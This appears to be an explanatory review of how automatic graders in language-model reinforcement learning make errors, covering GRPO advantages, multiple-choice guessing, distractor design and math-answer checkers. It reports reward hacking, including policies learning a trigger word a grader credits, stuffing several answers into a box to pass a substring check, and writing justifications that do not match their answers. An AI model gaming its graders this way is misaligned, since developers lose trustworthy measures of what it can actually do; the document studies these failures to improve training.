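# Checkable and Rubric-Based Rewards in Language Model Training: How Reliable the Grade Is and What the Model Learns from It

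## How a grade becomes a training signal

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The second stage, post-training, teaches it to do both more reliably. Post-training usually begins with supervised finetuning, where the model learns to imitate good example answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the grade on each answer determines how the model's weights change.

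For several years that grade mostly came from a reward model, a separate neural network that developers train on human preferences between pairs of answers. Training a language model on these grades is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. From late 2024 on, developers also trained heavily on grades from programs that compare the answer with a key or run the model's code, and from a second language model that works through a list of criteria. All of these graders make mistakes. How much harm a mistake does depends on how training converts the grade into changes to the model's weights, a calculation simple enough to do by hand.

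### Sampling, grading, reinforcing

The model being trained is called the policy, and each response it generates during training is called a rollout. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) divide a round of training into four steps. The policy generates a group of rollouts for the same prompt. A grader gives each rollout a reward, often just 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group. Finally, it adjusts the weights slightly so that rollouts with above-average rewards become more likely and those with below-average rewards become less likely. The policy doesn't need worked solutions because it learns from its own attempts.

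The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average reward as the yardstick. Write $r_i$ for the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar{r}$ for the average reward in its group and $s$ for the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage of rollout $i$ is then

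$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and the size sets how hard the update pushes.

Suppose a model gives four answers to one maths problem, and A and D are right while B and C are wrong. A perfect grader gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the population standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If the grader mistakenly marks B as right, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 1, the mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation falls to 0.43. A, B and D then all get +0.58, and C drops from −1 to −1.73 even though the answer hasn't changed.

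| Grading | A (right) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) | D (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| B credited by mistake | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| D refused by mistake | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Either mistake alone shrinks the gap between the average right answer and the average wrong one from 2 to about 1.15. Right answers still score higher on average, so a single mistake here weakens the training signal without reversing it.

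A false credit does more harm when the prompt is too hard for the policy and no answer in the group is correct. If all four answers are wrong and all four get 0, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If the grader credits one of the four by mistake, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and the prompt's entire training signal comes from the mistake. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a reasoning model with groups of 16, and in a group that size a single credited answer gets +3.87.

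A rare right answer gets a larger advantage than a common one partly because of the division by the standard deviation. Without the division, the only right answer in a group of 16 would get an advantage of 0.94, less than twice the 0.5 that a right answer gets in an evenly split group. With it, the advantages are 3.87 and 1. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open family of language models, leaves the division out because it inflates the advantages on questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never gets right.

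When the grade is for the outcome only, Shao and colleagues give every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a wrong step halfway through gets the same weight as the step that solved the problem. The full objective restrains training with clipping, which limits how much a single round of updates can gain by changing a rollout's probability, and with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself.

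This kind of reinforcement works only on outputs the policy already produces at least occasionally. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, correct solutions that start with zero probability stay at zero. Likewise, a loophole in the grader has no effect on training until a rollout exploits it, and the update then reinforces that rollout like any other success. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, states that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

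### From an answer key to a rubric

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the experimental precursor of R1, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 sampled answers per step. Grading more than five million answers requires an automatic grader. The grading formats in use differ mainly in how much judgment they require.

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade because the grader only has to compare the model's chosen option with an answer key. DeepSeek used 22,000 such questions in physics, chemistry, biology and a few other subjects, each with four to eight options.

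For short answers, the policy has to put its final result in an agreed place, such as a box, and a program extracts it and compares it with a reference. This already involves judgment, because somebody has to decide which ways of writing an answer count as the same. In an example from Gupta and Joshi, a checker that compares strings may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. *Olmo 3* normalizes the answer and then compares it using SymPy, a symbolic algebra library. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is too hard to determine.

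Because a coding problem has many correct solutions, the grader runs the program against a suite of tests instead of comparing it with a fixed answer key. Rad and colleagues draw this contrast and note that the tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Whoever writes the tests therefore decides which bugs affect the grade.

Language models can also act as graders, called judges. A judge with a reference answer in its prompt has the fairly narrow job of deciding whether the response agrees with that answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using one of Alibaba's earlier models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, in this way. It explains that a purely rule-based check can reject correct answers, and that a judge can handle varied tasks without strict formatting.

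A rubric, which involves the most judgment, is a list of weighted criteria that someone usually writes for one particular prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this format to train a model on medical and scientific questions. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded 16 rollouts per prompt using these criteria. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the response meets. Gunjal and colleagues show that the checkable formats are a special case of this, with a single criterion that an exact match or a test run can settle.

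Large training runs mix grading methods. DeepSeek trained R1 on checkable questions and on 66,000 prompts for general helpfulness, such as creative writing and role-play, and graded the helpfulness prompts with a reward model. The Qwen3 developers combined rules, a judge given a reference answer and a reward model in one training stage. A single policy can therefore learn from several graders that make different kinds of errors.

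### Why a checked answer looked hard to game

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, in *Tülu 3*, an openly documented post-training recipe. They kept the RLHF set-up but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. They trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts. Half were maths problems with known answers, from GSM8K and MATH, and half were instructions with constraints that a program can check. They present the method as a simplification of earlier work on bootstrapped reasoning and on learning from code execution.

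The gains were modest at first. Their 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. DeepSeek's results made the method famous a few months later. The company trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model, with no supervised finetuning, using rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

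Verifiable rewards took little compute, and they also seemed to protect against reward hacking, in which the training reward rises but what the designers wanted does not improve or gets worse. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because its researchers had found them susceptible to hacking in large-scale training. R1 did need a reward model for general prompts, but the researchers used it only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer exposure might lead to hacking. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already described rule-based checking as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and the Qwen3 developers likewise credit well-designed rules with preventing reward hacking. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* makes the milder claim that deterministic checks are harder to exploit than reward models.

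This evidence supports little more than the milder version. DeepSeek's experience is evidence that reward models hold up poorly when a policy is trained against them, but it doesn't show how well rules hold up. Lambert and colleagues had also seen some problems with verifiable rewards. When they loosened the KL penalty and let the policy drift further from its starting point, its average benchmark score typically fell, and they documented over-optimization on prompts with checkable constraints. A checker can also be hard to game and still often be wrong. For example, a program that rejects every correct answer written as a fraction gives the policy nothing to exploit, but it misgrades all of those answers.

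### What counts as a grading error

A grade is wrong when it differs from the intended reward, which is the reward the designers would give if they could grade perfectly. The training reward is the one the grader actually gives, and it is the only reward the optimization uses. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tracks both rewards during training. This requires a task with an exact check, so the paper uses sums of decimal numbers. Open-ended tasks have no exact check, so experimenters have to approximate the intended reward, for instance with a panel of stronger judges.

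A false positive is credit where the intended reward gives none. A false negative is credit refused where the intended reward gives it. The false-positive rate is the share of undeserving responses that get credit anyway, and the false-negative rate is the share of deserving ones that the grader turns down. (Subtracting both rates from 1 gives Youden's J, a measure of how informative the grader is.)

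Both rates depend on what the designers want to reward, which the grader cannot decide. Suppose a policy answers 100 maths problems and gets 60 final answers right, 10 of them through flawed reasoning or a guess. An answer key credits all 60. If the designers only want right final answers, the key has made no mistakes. If they want sound reasoning, only 50 responses deserved credit, and the key has credited 10 of the 50 that did not, for a false-positive rate of 20%. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat the choice of intended reward as part of the problem, and they count a right answer with flawed steps as a false positive only when the intended reward covers the reasoning. Such answers matter in training because the advantage applies to every token, so the flawed steps get the same weight as the correct result.

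DeepSeek applied two standards of correctness in training R1. In reinforcement learning, the reward for maths problems depended on the final answer. For some of the data in a later round of finetuning, DeepSeek-V3 acted as a judge, with instructions to count an answer as correct only if both its reasoning and its conclusion matched the reference. A solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning would therefore earn full accuracy credit in reinforcement learning, but a judge that followed its instructions would mark it wrong.

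A rubric that omits or misstates part of what makes a response good will give the policy a misleading training signal, even if the judge applies every criterion perfectly. Fixing this requires rewriting the rubric, since a better judge does not help.

It also matters whether the policy can learn to trigger or avoid the grader's errors. Egashira and colleagues define an error as random if, given whether the response is correct, it does not depend on anything else about the prompt or the response. For example, a grader that flips each verdict with 20% probability makes random errors. The policy cannot make these errors more or less frequent by changing how it writes its answers, so the error rates stay constant throughout training.

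A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or response, such as its notation, its length or a particular word, so error rates can change during training. If a checker rejects correct answers in one notation, the policy can learn to use another, and the false-negative rate falls. The false-positive rate can rise. For example, Egashira and colleagues built a grader that credits any response containing the word "Certainly". Suppose 2% of a policy's wrong answers contain it when training starts, so the false-positive rate is only 2%. Each of those answers gets a positive advantage whenever its group also contains an answer without credit, so the word can spread. If every response eventually contains it, the false-positive rate is 100%, even though the grader hasn't changed. A systematic false positive is exploitable when the policy can produce it often enough for training to reinforce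 it, and an error rate measured before training can badly understate the later rate.

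## Multiple-choice questions: an exact key and lucky answers

If every question has exactly one right option and the key lists it, a program can grade multiple-choice answers without error. But a policy that cannot solve a four-option problem still picks the right letter about a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess.

These lucky answers count as grading errors only if the designers want the model to do more than pick the right letter. Usually they do, since people seldom give a model a list of answers to choose from. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a study of real user conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks were multiple-choice queries.

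### How flawed reasoning earns credit

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model the chance that flawed reasoning lands on the right option as

$$\Pr[\text{right option} \mid \text{flawed reasoning}] = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of blind guessing. The chance that the policy prefers the right option for some other bad reason, such as the wrong options (distractors) being obviously silly, is $s$. Multiplying the result by the share of attempts with flawed reasoning gives the share of all attempts that earn credit by luck.

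Suppose a policy reasons soundly on 40% of its attempts, always picks the right option when it does, and guesses uniformly otherwise. With four options, lucky guesses make up 0.6 × 1/4 = 15% of all attempts. The key credits 55% of attempts in total, so 27% of the rewarded answers are chance-correct. With ten options, the lucky guesses fall to 6% of attempts and 13% of the rewarded answers. The same calculation for other policies gives these shares of rewarded answers that are chance-correct:

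| Attempts with sound reasoning | Two options | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 6% | 2% |
| 40% | 43% | 27% | 13% |
| 5% | 90% | 83% | 66% |

Luck therefore matters most on hard questions. If the policy cannot solve a question at all, it normally learns nothing from an open-ended version. With four options and a group of 16 rollouts, there is a 99% chance that at least one blind guess gets credit, and the update then depends entirely on luck. With ten options, the chance is still 81%.

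Wrong options that are easy to rule out can cancel the benefit of having many options. Suppose a policy reasons correctly on 40% of ten-option questions. On the rest, it picks the right option with probability $s = 0.6$ half the time and guesses uniformly the other half. Its flawed reasoning then succeeds 35% of the time, and 34% of its rewarded answers come from flawed reasoning. Both figures are higher than they would be with blind guessing among four options.

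Guo and colleagues also measured how often flawed reasoning earned credit. They had DeepSeek-V3.1 judge the reasoning in sampled responses from two small models, and people verified its judgments. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects, the rate was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. If all of that credit came from blind guessing and the reasoning stayed equally good, the rate with ten options should have been a fifth of the rate with two, or about 5%. The smaller drop suggests that something other than chance often led the small models to the right option, although the sample was only 400 annotated response pairs.

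### More options or better ones

Guo and colleagues tested whether adding options solves the problem of lucky answers. They took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the right answer and sampling from the wrong ones. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on each version with GRPO and tested every resulting model on all five formats. The table shows some of the results as percentages of questions answered correctly.

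| Options in training | Llama, two-option test | Llama, ten-option test | Llama, mean of all five | Qwen2, two-option test | Qwen2, ten-option test | Qwen2, mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3 | 52.4 | 63.1 | 77.6 | 46.7 | 58.9 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 56.2 | 65.5 | 72.2 | 48.6 | 59.2 |
| 6 | 79.6 | 57.9 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 49.7 | 59.1 |
| 8 | 76.8 | 58.2 | 65.9 | 67.7 | 48.4 | 57.2 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 68.7 | 50.1 | 58.8 |

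Using the same number of options in training and testing mattered more than lucky answers did. Llama always did best when the two numbers matched, and Qwen2 mostly did best when they were close. Two-option training gave the best results on two-option tests and the worst on ten-option tests, and for Qwen2 its overall average hardly differed from that of ten-option training. If lucky answers were the main problem, two-option training should have done worse on every test.

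Part of the explanation is that models trained on two options learn to favor the letters A and B. They still chose those letters too often when Guo and colleagues spread the right answers evenly over A to J. Two-option training also helped a larger model little, raising Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 62.6% to 62.9% on ten-option questions, while ten-option training raised it to 67.9%. So a policy can improve at the format it trains on without becoming much better at the subject. Training on a mixture of option counts avoided the worst mismatches and came close to the best single format on average.

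The quality of the wrong options made a clearer difference. Guo and colleagues reduced each question to two options and varied which wrong one they kept. They defined a wrong option's strength as its share of a model's wrong answers, estimated from eight samples per question. With the weakest wrong option, Llama scored 49.4% on the ten-option test and Qwen2 scored 39.9%. With the strongest, they scored 53.2% and 47.0%. Choosing the wrong option at random worked almost as well as using the strongest, at 52.4% and 46.7%, so most of the difference came from weak options lowering the scores.

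The training curves suggest why. With weak wrong options, the share of questions that the policy answered correctly in every rollout rose quickly, and its responses became shorter. A question that every rollout gets right no longer contributes to training, even if half of the reasoning is bad. A tempting wrong option keeps some flawed attempts from earning credit, so rewards within the group still differ.

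Guo and colleagues built a method called Iterative Distractor Curation on this result. The policy answers each question several times, and a generator model writes replacements for wrong options that the policy never picks. Once every wrong option attracts some answers, the method replaces the weakest whenever a new candidate is stronger. After seven rounds, it selects the version of the question with the largest number of effective wrong options, breaking ties by the lowest share of correct answers. In their small check on medical questions, the method cut the rate at which flawed reasoning received credit from 26% to 11%.

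The paper trained Qwen2 and Llama models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and averaged their accuracy over five medical benchmarks. Qwen2 went from 39.4% untrained to 40.9% with ordinary RLVR and 42.6% with the improved answer options. Llama went from 48.6% to 49.5% and 51.9%, respectively. The paper's headline gains of 3.2 and 3.3 points are measured against the untrained models, and the gains over ordinary RLVR are only 1.7 and 2.5 points. Even those smaller gains are uncertain, because in a repeat with three random seeds, ordinary RLVR averaged 39.3% and 48.6%, almost identical to the untrained scores in the main comparison.

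The method also has to avoid generating "wrong" options that are actually correct. Across 35,000 rounds of generation, the checking model caught 652 candidates that meant the same as the correct answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". If the checker misses one, the key marks a correct option as wrong, and a policy that picks it gets no credit.

This has apparently happened in MMLU-Pro, whose makers used GPT-4 Turbo to expand the older MMLU benchmark from four options per question to ten. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to audit both benchmarks for flaws teachers look for in exam questions. The share of questions flagged for having more than one correct answer rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro, and the share flagged for implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes, with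 "zero" as the answer and "does not change" as a supposedly wrong option. The auditing models make mistakes, so these percentages are rough. But the option-count experiments used MMLU-Pro, so they probably marked some correct answers wrong.

### Answering from the options alone

Wrong options can carry clues to the right answer, which makes the preference term in Guo and colleagues' formula more than a minor worry. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* by finetuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer without seeing the question. It reached 41% on held-out MMLU-Pro questions, where chance is about 10%, and 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%. On the second version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with two options per question, it reached 83%.

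Some of this success may reflect real knowledge, because a model can sometimes work out the question from the options, as Balepur and colleagues point out. In one of their examples, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it has inferred that the question is about recycling. They asked three strong models to answer from the options and also guess the question. On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of the items correctly, but only 6% of the items remained after they excluded those where the guessed question matched the real one.

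The objection is reasonable for benchmark scores but weaker for training. Without finetuning, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Finetuning on the right answers raised this to 41%, so gradient updates can teach a model to use clues it did not use before. Reinforcement learning also rewards right choices regardless of how the policy made them, although the policy sees the question and so may never need the clues. The finding also casts doubt on having models write better wrong options, because an option that fools the policy at first could later become easy to spot by its style.

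Models trained to reason at length seem to benefit most from seeing the options. Raman and colleagues gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before they started reasoning, and the gap was larger for reasoning models. Guessing explains only part of the gap. A model that solves 60% of questions without options would reach 70% on a four-option test by guessing on the rest. Raman and colleagues call any accuracy above that level exploitation, and nearly every model showed some.

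In only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them did the model work out an answer and then pick the closest option. Some of the remaining gap between the two formats may come from the open-ended grader, a program that compared numbers and formulas and could have rejected correct answers.

When Raman and colleagues hid the questions, even the weakest reasoning model scored higher than every non-reasoning model. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" reduced the reasoning models' average advantage from 12.6 points to 5.3. Harder option sets helped less reliably. Most models exploited MMLU-Pro less than MMLU, but reasoning models exploited MMLU-Pro more than other models exploited MMLU. This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' results, because they selected wrong options that their own policy had mistakenly chosen, while the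 extra options in MMLU-Pro are often implausible. Comparing reasoning models with other models gives only weak evidence about what causes this exploitation, since the two groups differ in much more than whether they trained on multiple choice.

### When the answer and the reasoning drift apart

The reward from an answer key doesn't depend on whether the policy's stated reasoning matches its answer. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of rewards, argues that a policy may retrieve or guess the answer first and then write a plausible justification for it. Doing so takes little effort and earns the same reward as any other path to the right answer.

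Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, observed a drift of this kind in a model that answers questions about images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with a reward for the final answer only and had a judge model compare the reasoning's conclusion with the boxed answer. In one response, the reasoning ended at −11, but the boxed answer was 10, which was correct and earned full credit. Accuracy rose from 51% to 54% during training, while the share of responses whose reasoning and answer did not match rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140.

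Most of those responses were wrong anyway. The share that were correct but inconsistent rose from 2% to 6%. If only consistent answers count, training produced almost no gain in accuracy, with the trained model scoring 47.4% and the untrained one 47.3%. The training questions were not all multiple choice, so the result concerns answer keys in general, but a short list of options makes it easier to reach the right answer without reasoning that supports it.

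Jia and colleagues reversed the drift by keeping the answer key and adding a second reward. A judge ranked the correct rollouts in each group by the quality of their reasoning, and the better ones received more reward. Accuracy rose to 55.9%, and 54.7% of answers were both correct and consistent. However, the reward now depended partly on a judge that can make mistakes.

### Rewriting the questions

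Many developers avoid the multiple-choice format. According to Guo and colleagues, the teams behind Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 either discarded multiple-choice questions or converted them into open-ended ones. The Nemotron-CrossThink team converted the suitable questions and dropped those that make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following...?"

Converting multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones by removing the options makes lucky answers much rarer, but many questions can't be converted. A simple text filter by Raman and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. Chandak and colleagues had people apply a stricter test, checking whether each question was specific enough to have a single correct answer without its options. More than half of the questions failed, and the remainder leaned towards science and mathematics. Converting every suitable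 question therefore shifts the mix of subjects away from those where the right answer is the best of several defensible ones.

Conversion also removes the wrong options, which reflect what the question writers knew about common confusions. Guo and colleagues compared three conversion methods with ordinary multiple-choice training on MedQA. Qwen2 averaged 40.4% to 40.9% with the converted questions and 40.9% with the originals. Llama averaged 50.5% to 50.9% with the converted questions and 49.5% with the originals. Improving the wrong options beat every conversion method for both models, but four of the five tests were multiple choice, which favours training in that format. On the fifth, PubMedQA, which asks for short answers, Llama did slightly better with converted questions.

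An open question also needs a grader that can recognize the right answer in different words. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained a medical model on multiple-choice questions converted to open ones. Their reward replaced the exact key with a check for whether the reference answer appeared somewhere in the boxed text, and the policy learned to exploit this by putting several answers in the box. It scored 25.2% on short-answer questions, while a model trained on the original multiple-choice versions scored 46.3%.

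### From one answer format to another

Multiple-choice training carries over to open questions less consistently in the rest of Taveekitworachai and colleagues' results than in that comparison. They tested medical models in three formats: multiple choice, short answers and ranked lists of possible answers. A list counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. A judge model checked the short answers and lists. All the models below started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the figures are percentages correct, averaged over the medical benchmarks.

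| Model | Multiple choice | Short answer | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before medical training | 13.4 | 43.2 | 40.0 |
| AlphaMed, trained by others on multiple choice | 40.5 | 9.5 | 19.3 |
| The authors' model, trained on multiple choice | 39.3 | 46.3 | 40.1 |
| The authors' model, trained on short answers | 36.8 | 25.2 | 3.6 |
| The authors' model, trained on ranked lists | 18.2 | 21.9 | 61.6 |

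AlphaMed and the paper's own multiple-choice model trained on the same questions and reached similar multiple-choice scores, but AlphaMed did far worse on short answers. AlphaMed had trained for about twice as many steps and without a reward for proper formatting. Neither difference clearly explains the gap, since doubling the training or removing the format reward barely changed multiple-choice accuracy in the paper's smaller experiments.

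AlphaMed probably still had much of the knowledge. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its short-answer score from 9.5% to 24.5%, and further reinforcement learning on short answers raised it to 38.4%.

The multiple-choice model is a better case, but it also improved mostly in the format it trained on, gaining 26 points on multiple choice and only three on short answers. The starting model's score of 13.4% also understated its ability, since a step-by-step prompt alone raised it to 31.2%. A large gain on multiple-choice tests can therefore come mostly from learning how to take them.

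### Why guessing pays

Removing the options makes a lucky guess less likely, but it does not remove the incentive to guess. Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the policy's best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero, even at one in a thousand.

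The main source for this argument is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make the same case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). The 2025 paper's proof assumes a finite set of possible responses and a grader that always gives abstentions 0 and gives at least one real answer 1. At least one answer must then have some chance of credit, even if the model has no information about the subject, so abstaining is never the best response. Many tests don't allow abstaining at all. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, have no "I don't know" option.

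This incentive affects GRPO's updates. For example, a group of 16 rollouts for a four-option question might contain eight abstentions and eight blind guesses, two of which are correct. The two correct rollouts get an advantage of +2.65 and the other 14 get −0.38. The guesses therefore get +0.38 on average, while each abstention gets −0.38, so the policy learns to abstain less on a question it cannot answer.

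The same incentive may encourage more elaborate guessing on open questions. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of science benchmarks, conjectures that models learn to guess an answer and then check whether it fits, because a reward for the final answer makes this strictly better than giving up. The paper does not test this hypothesis with a training experiment.

One remedy is to give an abstention more reward than a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" earns $r$, guessing raises the expected reward only when the chance $p$ of being right is greater than $r$. A penalty for wrong answers has the same effect. If a wrong answer earns $-w$ and an abstention earns 0, guessing is better than abstaining when $p$ is greater than $w/(1+w)$. On a four-option test, a penalty of one third makes a blind guess worth nothing on average, but a policy that can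 rule out two options should still guess.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Changing the size of the reward shifted the balance between accuracy and false answers.

However, the expected rewards at the start of training do not fully determine what the policy learns. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a model that judges whether a program is correct. The model can declare the program correct, which is rewarded whenever the tests miss a bug, or declare it buggy and supply an input that makes it fail. The paper compares a reward given only for inputs that made the program fail with one given at random, at the model's initial success rate. Both had the same expected value at first, but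 only the first increased as the model got better at finding bugs, and training could end with opposite behaviour.

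## Answers checked against a reference by rules, tests or a model

When a question has no list of options, a policy can write its answer in any form, and the grader must decide whether it matches the reference. A verifiable reward is reliable only if the reference is right, the grader reads the response correctly, and the check covers everything the designers wanted. Each of these conditions fails fairly often, and the resulting errors bias the reward in different directions.

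### Mistakes in the reference

Gupta and Joshi cite several studies of errors in reference data. About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, were wrong. So were about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which marks individual steps of maths solutions as right or wrong. Annotation errors were also found in 62% of a sample of tasks that require turning a question into a database query. These datasets have little in common, so the figures don't give a typical error rate for answer keys.

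Suppose the key to a maths problem says 12 and the right answer is 14. The grader then refuses every rollout that gets 14 and credits any rollout that makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. If no rollout gets 12, all the rewards are zero and the question merely drops out of training. The damage is worse when the mistake is a natural one, because the policy will sometimes make it too and training will reinforce it. (Experiments with wrong answers taken from the model's own errors do find that accuracy falls as their share grows.)

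A wrong reference can be hard to tell from a failed comparison. One surveyed study built labels that were meant to be wrong from answers a checker had rejected, but 16.4% of those labels turned out to be correct. Either the original reference was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent answer.

### How a program reads an answer

Chen, Yu and colleagues split the job into two functions in *xVerify* (2025), which introduces a family of models for checking answers. For a question $q$, a response $r$ and a reference answer $a$, the verdict is

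$$E(q, r, a) = \psi(\varepsilon(q, r),\, a)$$

The extraction function $\varepsilon$ picks the final answer out of the response, and the equivalence function $\psi$ returns 1 if that answer means the same as the reference and 0 otherwise. Most checkers normalize the answer and the reference before comparing them, by rewriting both in a standard form.

Suppose the reference answer to a problem is 1/2 and a response ends with 0.5 in a box. The program finds the box and extracts "0.5". (If the policy had given its answer in an ordinary sentence, some programs would have found nothing and returned a reward of 0.) Normalization removes spaces, dollar signs and similar clutter, but "0.5" has none. A program that then compares the two strings character by character returns 0 even though the answer is correct, while one that converts both to numbers returns 1. Converting to numbers isn't enough for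 an answer with a variable in it, such as (1 − p²)/3 against (−p² + 1)/3, so better checkers also subtract one expression from the other and use algebra software to see whether the result simplifies to zero.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured how well four such programs do this. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or using a different command for the same fraction. A program that rejects one of these answers has therefore made a mistake, and nobody has to judge the answers by hand. Two of the four programs were the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, with different extraction settings.

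| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Spacing and punctuation |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions, which crashed the parser |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction (the default) | 79.9% | Spacing and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression extraction | 53.8% | Spacing and punctuation |

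The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. With the default setting, spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. For example, the checker accepted a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

The simple string normalizer performs worse than this table suggests. Xin scored each program only on the kinds of answers it was designed to handle, so the normalizer's score leaves out sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. Even among the answers it was designed to handle, it rejected a quarter of the rewrites between fractions and decimals, such as 1/2 and 0.5.

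The cascade also accepted some wrong answers. Its numeric step treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. This tolerance is sensible for rounded decimals, but it also makes 10,001 count as correct when the answer is 10,000. Xin tested answers that were off by one. Where the cascade returned a verdict, it rejected all of them for references below 10,000 and accepted all of them for references of 10,000 or more. Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, which often have large whole numbers as answers.

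Models don't produce these rewrites equally often, so Xin's percentages don't estimate how many answers a checker would misgrade in training. For example, the full-stop bug doesn't affect the grades of a model that never puts a full stop inside the box. Estimating the rate in training requires real model responses.

### How often rules refuse right answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 model responses to questions from four maths datasets used for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the reference, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The paper then tested three rule-based checkers on responses from the strongest model in the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and repeated the test on WebInstruct-Verified, a broader dataset that includes physics and finance.

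All three checkers had a precision of at least 0.98, which means that at least 98% of the answers they accepted were right. Their recall, the share of right answers that they accepted, was lower:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

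Huang and colleagues' headline figure is that rule-based checkers reject 14% of correct responses, but this is the average for Verl's checker, which mostly compares strings. The other two checkers reject 7% to 8% of correct responses on maths. On general science, even the best of the three rejects 42%.

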